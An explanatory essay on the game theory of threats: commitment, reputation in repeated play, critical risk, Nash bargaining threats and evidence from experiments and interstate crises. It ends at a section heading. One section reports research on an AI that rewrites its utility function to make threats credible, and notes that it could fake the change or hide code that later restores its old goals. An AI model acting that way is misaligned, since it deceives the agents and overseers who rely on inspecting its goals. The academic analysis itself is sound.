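A threatener can hand the decision to an agent who gains by carrying out the threat and doesn't bear the loss of 5. A motorist who threatens to sue over a minor accident may not convince anyone, but Schelling notes that his insurance company can, because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. Slantchev describes serious proposals to give West Germany direct control of NATO nuclear weapons, on the theory that Germans could commit more credibly than Americans to using them against a Soviet invasion. Delegation fails if the target believes that the threatener can still overrule the agent. If the target is wrong about this, it may defy the threat and the agent may then carry it out.

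#### Standing

People can also stake their standing by making a threat in public. Schelling observes that if national representatives arrange to face accusations of appeasement over every small concession, conceding becomes too damaging for them. This works only if the public learns both what they demanded and what they settled for, so the other side may insist on secret talks. The other side may also help the threatener find an excuse for backing down. Suppose carrying out the threat has a payoff of −5, and backing down has a payoff of −6 because of the embarrassment. If a clever reading of the original threat reduces the embarrassment from 6 to 2, the threatener will prefer to back down.

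Some devices give the threatener a motive it would otherwise lack. American troops in Western Europe were too few to defeat a Soviet invasion, but the invaders would have had to kill tens of thousands of them. Slantchev thinks their deaths would have forced the United States to fight even if it cared little about Europe.

#### Doubts about the devices

In *Credibility and deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) argue that it is also inconsistent to assume that states can commit themselves to irrational acts. This criticism is fair when a state has only declared that it is committed. It is weaker when the state would really forfeit something by not carrying out the threat, because that makes carrying it out rational, or when a machine would carry out the threat, because the state then has no choice to make.

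Zagare's evidence about actual states may be more damaging. He cites research by Vesna Danilovic, who found that a state's interests in a region predict the success of deterrence there much better than its use of coercive bargaining tactics does. If so, governments judge one another's threats mainly by what the threatening state wants, and the commitment devices in Schelling's essay matter less in diplomacy than in theory.

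### Agents that rewrite their own utility functions

People can't usually decide to become vengeful, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider a machine that could in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. It would normally want to keep its goals, because it judges any change by the goals it has now. An agent that wants only paperclips will reject a plan to start wanting thumbtacks, since that would mean fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may still gain by changing its utility function if it cares how other agents treat it and they can at least partly observe the change.

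In their example, the machine wants Alice to be nice and threatens to punish her if she is mean. Alice knows that punishing her would waste resources, so she ignores the threat. The machine would do better if it could visibly change its utility function to include a large penalty for breaking its word. In the threat game, a penalty of 6 would be enough. Under the old utility function, this has the same expected value as a forfeit, 15p − 5, but nobody holds the money, so the target cannot pay anyone for a release. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had suggested in 2008 that an artificial agent might deter attackers by giving itself a preference for costly revenge.

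A target could use the same method. If it gave itself an extra penalty of more than 40 for giving in, complying would be worse than −50, and it would refuse even if it were certain of punishment. A threatener that saw this in time would have no reason to threaten. If the threatener had already bound itself, the target would refuse and the threatener would carry out the threat. Miller and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what should count as giving in. A barista also withholds a latte until she is paid $3.95, so a carelessly worded penalty would stop the agent from buying coffee.

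The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes a gentler defence called a surrogate goal. The target adopts a new goal that it didn't originally value and makes it slightly easier to threaten than the things it does value. A threatener then has reason to threaten the new goal instead, and carrying out the threat does no harm by the target's original standards. This works only if the threatener believes that the target will respond to threats against the new goal as it would have to threats against the things it originally valued.

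All of these changes have to be believable, and machines lack the evolved signs of anger that help make human threats convincing. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents could show each other their code, or have a program they both trust inspect the code and report only their utility functions. But an agent would better serve its original goals if it could convince others that it had changed without changing. It might also make a real change but hide a virus in its code that would later restore its old utility function. The changed agent would not want this, so it would have to search its own code for the virus. Other agents would also know that there might be a virus, so they would give less weight to the change, and the agent would gain less by making it.

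## Reputation across repeated encounters

If a loan shark lets one debtor off, the others may hear of it and stop paying. Punishing that debtor recovers nothing from him, but it may protect what the loan shark expects to collect from everyone else. This works only if later targets see what he does now and expect him to do the same again. He doesn't need to enjoy punishing people or to commit himself in advance.

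### An endless series

Suppose the threatener plays the threat game against a new target every month, without end, and each target knows how the threatener treated the earlier ones. Targets comply as long as the threatener has never backed down. Once it backs down, every later target refuses.

The discount factor, d, is the value today of one unit of utility in the next encounter. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 now, and a payoff of 10 the month after is worth 8.1. After a refusal, carrying out the threat loses 5 and secures 10 in every later encounter. Those later payoffs are worth

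10d + 10d² + 10d³ + … = 10d/(1 − d)

Backing down yields 0 now and 0 from then on. Carrying out the threat is therefore at least as good if 10d/(1 − d) is at least 5, which requires d to be at least 1/3. At d = 0.9 the later payoffs are worth 90, so the threatener should carry out the threat. At d = 0.2 they are worth only 2.5, so it should back down.

The discount factor, d, can also allow for the chance that the series will stop. A threatener that cares equally about all months, but thinks after each encounter that there is an even chance of another, has a d of 0.5 and should still punish.

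With a high enough discount factor, then, even an act-by-act maximiser can carry out its threats, but whether it does depends entirely on what the targets expect. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that the same endless series has an equilibrium in which every target refuses and the threatener never punishes anyone. If targets will refuse no matter what the threatener has done, it gains nothing by punishing them. There are infinitely many other equilibria, including some in which, say, every tenth target refuses without being punished and the rest comply. Subgame perfection therefore doesn't determine whether a maximiser facing an endless series of targets will carry out its threats.

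### The chain-store paradox

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974, published in a journal in 1978), Selten considered a series of encounters with a known end. In Trockel's retelling in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (1986), a chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If he does, the chain either accepts him or starts a price war. The chain gets 5 in a town without a rival, 2 if it accepts one and 0 from a price war. The competitor gets 2 if the chain accepts him, 1 if he invests his money elsewhere and 0 from a price war. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns.

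The same reasoning applies to 20 rounds of the threat game. In the last round there are no later targets to impress, so the threatener would back down, and the target refuses. In the nineteenth round, the threatener knows that the last target will refuse whatever happens now. Punishing would lose 5 and gain nothing, so the threatener would back down again, and the nineteenth target refuses too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The threatener therefore gets 0 in total, when it would have got 200 if every target had complied.

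Hardly anyone believes that people would behave like this. Selten expected the chain to fight early on and most competitors to stay away until near the end. He called this conflict with the theory a "disturbing disagreement" and thought explaining it would take a theory of limited rationality, in which someone can understand the induction and still not act on it.

Even after the threatener has punished 15 refusals in a row, the sixteenth target, reasoning backwards from the last round, is still certain that it can refuse without being punished. Milgrom and Roberts trace this to the assumption that the payoffs are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on). Under that assumption, targets can learn nothing from what the threatener does.

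Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, applied his general advice to this game and argued that the chain should estimate how competitors will react to an early price war. If it thinks they expect past behaviour to continue, it should fight. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, agreed that this can give the intuitive result, but objected that the analyst has to make up the competitors' reactions. They wanted to derive those reactions from the competitors' own interests.

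### A small suspicion

Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts in a companion article, dropped the assumption that targets are certain what kind of threatener they face. Suppose targets think there is a small probability s, called their suspicion, that the threatener is relentless. A relentless threatener carries out its threat after every refusal, perhaps because it enjoys punishing or follows a fixed rule. Any other threatener is an ordinary maximiser with the usual payoffs. The threatener knows which kind it is.

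If an ordinary threatener ever backs down, s falls to zero for good, because a relentless one never backs down. Selten's induction then applies to all the remaining rounds, so the threatener loses everything it could still have gained from its reputation.

In the last round, only a relentless threatener would punish, so the target expects punishment with probability s. It complies if s is above 0.2, the usual threshold in the threat game.

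With two rounds left, an ordinary threatener might punish a refusal in order to look relentless to the last target. If s is already above 0.2, it punishes for certain. If s is lower, neither simple policy is stable:

- If it always punished, punishing would be no evidence of relentlessness. The suspicion would stay below 0.2, the last target would refuse, and the threatener would have lost 5 for nothing.
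- If it never punished, punishing would prove that a threatener was relentless. An ordinary one could then punish once, lose 5 and collect 10 from the last target, so it would want to punish after all.

In equilibrium, the threatener punishes just often enough that a punishment raises the suspicion to exactly 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, the new suspicion is the earlier suspicion, s, divided by the overall probability of punishment. That probability must therefore be s/0.2, or 5s. The target complies if 5s is above 0.2, which means s is above 0.04.

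By the same reasoning, a punishment with three rounds left has to raise the suspicion to 0.04. The probability of punishment is then s/0.04, or 25s, and the target complies if s is above 0.008. Each extra round divides the threshold by five, so with n rounds left the target complies if s is above 0.2ⁿ.

The table applies this to a suspicion of 1%.

| Rounds left, including this one | Target complies if suspicion is above | Chance of punishment if suspicion is 1% | Target's choice at 1% |
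|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00032 | 1 | Complies |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 1 | Complies |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.25 | Complies |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Refuses |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | Refuses |

In a series of 20 rounds, an ordinary threatener collects 180 if the targets think there is a 1% chance that it is not ordinary, because the first 18 comply. It would collect nothing if they were certain that it was ordinary. Even a one-in-a-million chance would make targets comply whenever nine or more rounds remained.

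If one of the early targets refused by mistake, the threatener would punish it. With ten rounds left, punishing loses the threatener 5 but keeps the next seven targets compliant, which is worth 70.

### The last few rounds

The nineteenth target refuses, because its 1% suspicion that the threatener is not ordinary is below the 4% threshold. An ordinary threatener then punishes with a probability of about 4% and otherwise backs down. If it backs down, the last target knows that it is ordinary and refuses. If it punishes, the suspicion rises from 1% to 20%, and the last target is indifferent between complying and refusing. In equilibrium this target complies half the time, so punishing has an expected utility of −5 + 0.5 × 10 = 0. Backing down has the same expected utility, so the threatener is willing to choose at random. If the last target refuses, an ordinary threatener always backs down.

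Few people would decide by lottery whether to punish someone. Milgrom and Roberts avoid such lotteries by assuming that ordinary threateners lose different amounts by punishing and that targets can't see how much each one loses. Those who lose little carry out the threat and the others don't, so to the target the decision looks much like a random choice.

Milgrom and Roberts's version also explains why a threatener would ever have to punish anyone. When targets are identical, as in the threat game, early targets comply and the threatener only has to be ready to punish them. Milgrom and Roberts let targets differ too, so a few may have so much to gain by refusing that they refuse even when punishment is certain. The threatener punishes these to keep the others compliant, but shouldn't have to do so often. In one example, where every target has at least a fairly good alternative to refusing,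 a threatener that always punishes meets at most 4 refusals if the initial suspicion is about one in a thousand, and at most 9 if it is about one in a million, however long the series.

None of this works for a threatener that cares too little about the future. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary threatener backs down at the first refusal if the discount factor is below a threshold, again 1/3 in the threat game. Targets then comply only if their suspicion is above 0.2, as in a single encounter.

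### How much the suspicion explains

A threat may deter its targets even if they all know that the threatener would lose by carrying it out. In an example by Milgrom and Roberts, a firm threatens two newcomers in turn, and both know that it would lose by fighting them. The firm doesn't know whether the second newcomer knows this, so it would fight the first in the hope of leaving the second in doubt. The first newcomer foresees this and stays away. The chain-store result therefore depends on common knowledge of the payoffs, a very strong assumption about any real group of people.

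Kreps and Wilson also show that their equilibrium is essentially the only one, provided that punishing a refusal never makes targets less suspicious. This is an advantage over the endless series, which has infinitely many equilibria. But they admit that the answer depends heavily on which suspicion the analyst assumes. They think, but haven't proved, that carefully chosen small doubts could produce almost any behaviour, and game theory has no rule for choosing which doubts to assume.

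Trockel accepts the 1982 models as an account of real markets but thinks they leave Selten's original puzzle unsolved, because Selten assumed there was no uncertainty. In Trockel's own solution, the chain secretly chooses its response before the rival decides whether to enter. He argues that this change in timing is unimportant because the response takes effect only if the rival enters. A plan to fight then passes the equilibrium test, but only because the model leaves out the chain's choice after entry. If the chain can still reconsider at that point, the difficulty remains.

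### Laboratory tests

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested the theory with loans instead of threats. In each of eight rounds, a lender could make a loan, which the borrower could then repay or keep. Most borrowers did better by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a small proportion of them payoffs that favoured repaying. In equilibrium, the other borrowers should imitate this minority by repaying at first, then default increasingly often towards the end.

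After playing the eight-round series many times, people did roughly this, though borrowers repaid more often than predicted and kept repaying until later in the series. Camerer and Weigelt calculated that this behaviour would be rational if lenders held a "homemade" belief that there was a 17% chance that a borrower would prefer to repay, on top of the chance the experimenters had set. In the threat game, a suspicion of 17% would make every target but the last comply.

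Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour did not change in the direction the theory predicts, and homemade beliefs could not explain the difference. A belief that an experimenter infers from the results can make almost any theory fit one set of data, so the second test is stronger evidence than the first.

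Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had monopolists play the chain-store game against a different potential competitor in each of eight rounds. Monopolists who would have earned more in the round by accepting a competitor often fought the early ones. They did so even in sessions where the experimenters had included no monopolists who gained by fighting, so players seem to have arrived already suspecting that such monopolists might exist. Several of the theory's detailed predictions failed. In the seventh round, half of the inexperienced monopolists who had never backed down were still fighting, although only one competitor was left to deter.

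Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs with students at Princeton and varied the number of challengers. A defender earned 300 points if a challenger stayed out, 160 for backing down and 70 for fighting. Challengers knew that one defender in three had payoffs that favoured fighting. With eight challengers, an ordinary defender should always fight the first three, and those three should stay out. With four challengers, reputation is worth less, so defenders should back down more often and early challengers should enter more often.

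In both the shorter and the longer series, most challengers entered in the first round and most ordinary defenders backed down. First-round defenders were actually 24 percentage points less likely to fight when they had eight challengers to face than when they had four. Even after playing the longer series four times, about half of them backed down in the first round. In a questionnaire, some explained that 160 was more than 70, which is true of a single round but leaves out the challengers still to come.

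From the second round on, defenders fought more, and those who had never backed down faced fewer challenges. Many kept fighting into the second-to-last round, well after the theory predicts they would start backing down. Tingley and Walter suggest that players didn't notice this mistake because it reduced their payoffs so little, and that some people disliked looking weak while anyone was watching. One player advised backing down in the fourth and last round because nobody would see the result.

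A taste for fighting can't explain most of this. When other students played the game only once, ordinary defenders chose to fight 8% of the time. This is good evidence that people will punish for the sake of later encounters, even though they calculate the benefit badly. In the main experiment, though, defenders chose their response before learning whether the challenger had entered, so they never had to decide after an actual entry. Tingley and Walter compared this procedure with deciding after entry in the single-round game and found almost no difference.

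Experiments with less simplified markets have given mixed results. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) report that the first attempt to produce predatory pricing in a laboratory failed even under very favourable conditions. A second attempt succeeded, but later researchers using the same design could not reproduce the result.

### What reputation requires

Milgrom and Roberts think reputations will develop wherever people are unsure about one another's motives or options and either deal with each other repeatedly or can observe one another's past dealings. If nobody learns how a threatener treated the last target, punishing that target can't influence the next one. A threatener should therefore prefer to make its threats in public if it wants a reputation for toughness, and in private if it expects to back down.

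Later targets must also think their case resembles the earlier ones. A landlord who has evicted three tenants for late rent gives the fourth good reason to pay on time, but little reason to believe he would burn down the building. Among states, where no two crises are much alike, the evidence is divided. Tingley and Walter cite Walter's finding that governments with a reputation for toughness deterred later separatists, but also several studies of international crises that found that reputation did not affect how leaders behaved.

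A target that expects to meet the same threatener again may want its own reputation for refusing. Kreps and Wilson analyse a series of encounters in which each side suspects that the other might never give in. Both may then hold out for many rounds, losing in each one, because whoever gives in first loses the rest of the series. Milgrom and Roberts see something similar in the price war between the coffee brands Folger's and Maxwell House. A target that plays only once has much less reason to hold out, since later targets would get most of the benefit.

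Reputation also needs a future. In the last round of the threat game, a target with a suspicion above 0.2 will comply, so a reputation built up earlier can make a final threat succeed. It gives an ordinary threatener no reason to carry that threat out if the target refuses anyway, because no later target remains to learn from the punishment. (Gauthier's defence of threats made under a general policy doesn't rest on reputation, so it could apply even here.)

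The same is true of any threat that would leave nobody to deter once carried out. A government that has threatened to answer a nuclear attack with all-out war may have spent decades proving its resolve in smaller disputes. Its enemy may hold back because of that record, or because it is unsure what the government wants, which can deter it even in a single encounter. But if the attack comes and retaliation would destroy both countries, the government can't justify retaliating by what it would gain in later disputes.

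## How large and how certain a threat needs to be

An enemy that doubts whether a government would retaliate may still hold back, because it has to weigh even a small chance of ruin against what it hopes to gain. A target that refuses a threat risks suffering it, and the threatener risks having to carry it out. Both sides can calculate how much risk they should accept.

### The critical risk

Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, used a term from his earlier lecture on blackmail for the point at which a target should give in. The target's critical risk is the highest chance of punishment that it will bear before it complies. To derive it, let C be what the target loses by complying and H what it loses if the threatener carries out the threat, both compared with refusing and going unpunished. If the target thinks the chance of punishment is q, it loses qH on average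 by refusing. Complying is better when qH is greater than C, so

critical risk = C/H

In the threat game this is 10/50, the same threshold of 0.2 as before.

The threatener must get the target's estimate of the risk above the target's critical risk, either by raising the estimate or by lowering the critical risk. Halving the demand to 5 or doubling the harm to 100 would lower the critical risk to 0.1. A demand of 60 would raise it to 1.2, so the target would refuse even if punishment were certain. To raise the target's estimate, the threatener can bind itself to carry out the threat or put up a forfeit. Ellsberg also suggested that the threatener could appear irrational or make the target unsure what would be rational. He thought that successful blackmail was ultimately an art because all these estimates are subjective.

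Slate (2013) retells a case from December 1958, a few months before Ellsberg's lecture. An old woman put a glass of colourless liquid on a bank counter and passed the teller a note. She claimed that the glass held acid and that she would splash it on the teller unless she got what she wanted. The teller could doubt both claims and still have good reason to pay. The money belonged to the bank, so C was small for the teller, while H was enormous. If the burns would be a thousand times worse for the teller than handing over the money, a one-in-a-thousand chance of being burned would be enough reason to pay.

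Ellsberg used the same comparison to explain why American threats worked against the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 and failed against North Vietnam from 1964. Soviet leaders could remove their missiles from Cuba without endangering their regime, and President Kennedy made this easier by privately telling them that American missiles would leave Turkey. They also had good reason to expect an attack, because Congress and America's allies supported Kennedy. The North Vietnamese leaders had far more to lose by giving in, so their critical risk was much higher, and they had less reason to believe that the United States would carry out its ultimate threats. Ellsberg thought the Americans could do very little to change either. He also thought many officials were wrong to believe that the dispute mattered less to North Vietnam than to the United States.

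Frightening the other side can also backfire by provoking it to strike first. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) uses "critical risk" for a different threshold, the chance of being attacked above which a nuclear power would rather strike first. Suppose peace is worth 0 to it, striking first −30 and being struck first −100. It would then strike if it put the chance of an attack above 0.3. Ellsberg's example is a plan to base vulnerable American missiles in Europe. The missiles would be dangerous if the Americans fired first but easy to destroy beforehand, so Soviet leaders would have more reason both to expect an attack and to strike before it came.

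### Making punishment less than certain

If the target will comply at a risk of 0.2, the threatener has no need to make punishment certain. Schelling calls a threat of possible punishment a fractional threat. Suppose the threatener binds itself to a lottery that punishes a refusal with a probability just above 0.2 and otherwise lets the matter drop. A target that understands this will still comply. If it refuses anyway, perhaps because the message never arrived, the threatener loses 5 about a fifth of the time, or 1 on average. If p is again the chance of compliance, the threat is worth

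10p − 1(1 − p) = 11p − 1

which is above zero whenever p is greater than 1/11. With certain punishment, p had to be above 1/3.

| Chance of compliance | Value of threatening certain punishment | Value of threatening a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 8.9 |

The lottery helps only when something goes wrong, because an excessive threat does no extra harm if it works. Schelling imagines someone who has a grenade but would have preferred tear gas. If he could be sure of compliance, he might as well threaten to set off the grenade, but otherwise he would do better to threaten a small chance of setting it off.

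The table assumes that the chance of compliance is the same for both threats, which is reasonable if targets refuse because of lost messages, or if they resemble Schelling's two kinds of burglar, those who steal for money and are easy to deter and those who steal for fun and would ignore any available threat. The assumption is less reasonable if critical risks vary widely. Suppose half of all targets comply at a risk of 0.2, another 30% comply only at 0.6, and the rest never comply. Threatening a risk of 0.2 is worth 4.5, threatening 0.6 is worth 7.4, and threatening certain punishment is worth 7. The threatener should choose 0.6 because the additional compliance outweighs the additional punishment.

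A threat can also be carried out by accident before the target has time to comply. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. They may crash before the hitchhiker understands the threat. Suppose the chance of such an accident is always 80% of the chance of punishment after a refusal, and the target complies if there is no accident. A threat of certain punishment then causes an accident 80% of the time and is worth −2, while a threat of a 20% chance of punishment causes one 16% of the time and is worth 7.6.

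### Leaving something to chance

A threatener can't create a 20% risk by announcing that it might punish, because a target that knows the threatener can still back down will put the risk at zero. Schelling's solution is for the threatener to leave the punishment partly to chance. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown both himself and his companion, his companion won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it may capsize even if he doesn't want it to, so his companion has a reason to do as he asks.

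Schelling pictures the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom. Two people roped together on such a slope can endanger each other even if neither is willing to jump. In his most artificial example, a government sets up a box containing a roulette wheel that has a known chance of starting a war each day. The government can't switch the wheel off, and it will run until the other side complies.

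Real governments create risk in less tidy ways. In a crisis, Schelling argues, they put their forces on alert, act on incomplete information and delegate decisions to people who may judge the situation differently. A limited war can grow into an all-out war that neither side would have chosen. He therefore thought that Western troops in Europe could deter a Soviet attack even if they were likely to lose the battle, because fighting them would raise the chance of a much larger war.

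A threat that carries only a risk of disaster can also remain credible after a state defies it. If no disaster follows, the state has learned little about the risk, just as somebody who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the game safe. But a government that promised certain retaliation and then did nothing would find it much harder to make the same threat again.

### Whether a maximiser would start the process

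The threatener must be willing to start a process that might cause the final harm, but it doesn't need to be willing to inflict that harm itself. In the threat game, starting a process with a 0.2 risk of that harm after a refusal loses the threatener 1 on average, compared with 0 for doing nothing. An act-by-act maximiser therefore won't start the process if it can't change what the target does. Backward induction gives the same result as before, with −1 in place of −5.

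Leaving something to chance therefore makes the problem five times smaller but does not remove it. A forfeit of just over 1 would be enough to make the threatener start the process, compared with just over 5 before. A mild preference for punishing would also be enough.

The answer changes if the process takes time and the target can end it by complying. Suppose that each week brings a 1% chance of the harm, and that only compliance can stop the process. A target that holds out for one more week before giving in has an expected loss of 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.4, against 10 for giving in now, so it should give in immediately. Even if the target takes a week to react, the threatener's expected payoff from starting the process is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 = 9.85, so after a refusal, starting the process is far better for the threatener than dropping the matter. A target that foresaw this would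 have complied before the process started.

This depends on the threatener being unable to stop. If it can stop, the target may hold out in the hope that the threatener will lose its nerve, and Schelling accepts that the threatener has to win that contest. Backward induction is also a problem, as in the chain-store game, if both sides know which week will be the last. The target would have no reason to comply once that week was over, so the threatener wouldn't run the risk in that week or any earlier one. Two maximisers can still end up in such a contest if each is unsure how much the other will endure.

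A government may also create the risk for reasons unrelated to making threats. For example, putting its forces on alert to protect them from a surprise attack also increases the danger of accidental war. This is probably the most convincing case for a maximiser, because the alert would be its best act even if it deterred nobody.

### When both sides choose how likely they are to retaliate

In *Optimal Deterrence* (1985), the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Marc Kilgour applied similar reasoning to two states that deter each other. They started from the game of Chicken, in which each side would gain from an unanswered attack but retaliation leads to the worst outcome for both. Suppose, for example, that peace is worth 3 to each state, an unanswered attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 2 to the victim, and war is worth 1 to both. If the victim will retaliate with probability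 r, the attacker expects 4 − 3r. The threat deters an attack if this is less than the 3 the attacker gets from peace, which is the case when r is above 1/3.

Each state can therefore deter the other while leaving a good chance that it won't retaliate. But the victim of an attack gets a payoff of 2 by holding back and 1 by retaliating, so a state that could reconsider after being attacked would never retaliate. Brams and Kilgour's solution therefore requires the states to commit beforehand to a high enough probability of retaliation.

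### Nash's optimal threats

Ellsberg and Schelling mostly take the demand as given and ask how large the threat should be. But a target that fears punishment more might also agree to a larger demand. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because the parties are in effect negotiating how much the target will give up to avoid an outcome that is bad for both.

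Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, worked out which threats would be best in such a negotiation. First, each player independently chooses a threat and becomes bound to carry it out if they fail to agree. Then they bargain, and any agreement they reach is enforceable. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games With Contracts*, give the rule for the second stage. If d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs that the players would get from carrying out their threats, they agree on the payoffs u₁ and u₂ that make

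(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible.

Suppose the threat game's payoffs are sums of money, each player values every unit of money equally however much they have, and they can agree on any payment instead of only 10. If they fail to agree, the threatener loses 5 and the target loses 50. A payment of t gives a product of (t + 5)(50 − t), which is highest when t is 22.5. The table compares this threat with some others the threatener might have chosen.

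| Threat | Threatener's loss if talks fail | Target's loss if talks fail | Payment agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 1 | 30 | 14.5 |
| As in the threat game | 5 | 50 | 22.5 |
| Ruinous | 60 | 90 | 15 |

The payment is half the difference between the two losses. The ruinous threat would hurt the target most, but it would hurt the threatener so much more than the others that it brings in less than the threat of losing 5 and inflicting 50. The best threat is the one with the largest gap between the losses. (The simple subtraction works only because both losses are in money, which one player can hand to the other. Nash's rule doesn't otherwise require anyone to compare the players' utilities.)

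The target can also choose a threat. If it commits to doing 15 more damage to the threatener when talks fail, at a further loss of 5 to itself, the threatener's loss from failed talks rises to 20 and the target's to 55, and the payment falls to 17.5. The target never has to carry out this threat, because in Nash's theory the players always reach an agreement.

Nash's theory shows which threat a maximiser should choose if it can bind itself to carrying out the threat. The theory assumes this ability, without explaining where it comes from. An unbound maximiser would back down once the talks had failed.

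Abreu and Pearce explain how a player might get the same result without binding herself to a threat. In their game, two players keep acting and making offers until they sign an enforceable contract, and there is a small chance that each is stubborn by nature. An ordinary player can secure almost all of the payoff Nash's theory gives her by imitating a stubborn one. She always demands the share Nash's theory would give her, and she carries out the threat Nash recommends until the other player gives in. A maximiser may thus spend some time carrying out a threat that hurts her because she expects to gain overall. In a later article, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) again find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a game without a fixed end than in Nash's original setting. Both versions rely on enforceable contracts,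 which hostile states, or a kidnapper and a family, may not have.

### Private information

A threatener that has bound itself may have to carry out its threat because it can't tell which targets are afraid of it. Suppose that 70% of targets have the usual payoffs and comply, while the other 30% don't fear the punishment and refuse. If the threatener has bound itself to punish every refusal, the threat is worth

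10 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 = 5.5

The threat is clearly worth making, and the threatener will carry it out 30% of the time. The threatener loses 5 each time it punishes, but it expected some of these losses when it made the threat. If it had bound itself to punish with a probability of 20%, the threat would be worth 10 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the threatener would punish in only 6% of cases.

The threatener might avoid punishing anyone by asking for less. If the fearless targets would lose 8 from the punishment, they would pay slightly less than 8 to avoid it. The threatener could then demand that amount from everyone and get nearly 8, which is better than 5.5. But if they would lose only 4, a demand that everyone accepted would bring in less than 4, so the threatener does better to demand 10 and accept that 30% will refuse. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the same trade-off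 for states, which want the largest possible concessions but run a greater risk of war by demanding more.

Both sides would gain if the fearless targets could identify themselves. The threatener would save the 5 it loses by punishing them, and they would escape the punishment. But the threatener can't rely on a target's claim to be fearless, because if it did, frightened targets would make the same claim to save 10.

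The political scientist James Fearon made this a central part of his explanation of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting harms both sides, so two states should usually both prefer some settlement to a war, and he asked why they sometimes fail to find one. One of his answers is that each state has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent both to get better terms. A state may then make a demand it would not have made with full information, be refused, and go to war. This explains why a rational state would risk a refusal, but it doesn't by itself explain why the state would fight after being refused if by then it would rather back down.

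Military preparations can convey more than words. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, emphasises that they are costly from the start and can also change the balance of power. The change in the balance of power matters more when a state's demand has been refused and it must decide whether to fight. Money spent on moving troops is gone whether or not the state fights, but if the troops' new position makes victory easier, fighting may become better than backing down.

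### How often states' threats succeed

Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* is a dataset of cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded, under threat of military force, that another change the status quo. It leaves out deterrent threats, and Sechser warns against assuming that they succeed for the same reasons. People tend to dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so a target may resist more strongly when it has to give something up. In Ellsberg's terms, this would raise C and therefore the critical risk.

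In *Standoffs*, a chapter of a book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for compellence, partly because they do little to help a state take territory. They find that compellent threats by nuclear states succeed no more often than those by other states. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that increasing the threatened harm is enough to make a threat more effective. Part of the explanation may be that stronger states demand more. If both the harm and the demand are five times as large, the critical risk is unchanged, although a successful threatener gets five times as much.

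*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. The other 70% of threats were not necessarily carried out, since the threatening state can also back down.

A success rate of this kind is hard to interpret because governments choose which disputes to enter. Suppose that in 60 of 100 disputes the weaker side gives in before anybody makes an explicit threat. In the other 40 the stronger side makes an explicit threat, and it succeeds in 12. A researcher who counts only explicit threats will report a success rate of 30%, even though the stronger side got its way in 72 of the 100 disputes.

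Downes and Glaser argue that when states can choose whether to enter a crisis, those that enter tend to be well matched in commitment and capability. The outcome then depends on what the two sides signal during the crisis, and nobody can predict it from what was known beforehand. When a state could not stay out, its own and its opponent's nuclear forces should affect the result more, because neither side had already taken them into account. A large nuclear advantage could therefore matter a great deal but make little difference to the overall success rate.

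*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* draws on more than 124,000 archival documents and covers every compellent military mobilisation and verbal threat by an American president since 1970. Its results cast doubt on several explanations of why threats succeed, including reputation, spending money on visible preparations, and "hand-tying", or making it harder to back down. The study covers only one powerful country, so these tactics may still work for others. Presidents may also use them mainly against opponents already unlikely to give in, which would make the tactics look less effective than they are.

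The same difficulty affects any estimate of how often states carry out their threats. A government that would back down after a refusal, and expects its opponent to realise this, has less reason to threaten. Governments that are prepared to fight are therefore likely to be overrepresented among those whose threats meet with refusal, so how often that group follows through is poor evidence of what an average government would do.

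## Intending an act that it would be irrational to perform

Some threateners can't bind themselves, will never make another threat and would get no satisfaction from punishing anyone. Such a threatener could still try to resolve sincerely to punish a refusal. Suppose the target can tell a sincere threat from a bluff, ignores bluffs and complies with sincere threats 90% of the time. In the threat game, a sincere resolution is then worth 8.5 and a bluff nothing, so a maximiser has a strong reason to intend to carry out the threat. But it also knows that it would do better to back down if the target refused, and it is not obvious that anyone can intend an act while knowing this.

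### Special deterrent situations

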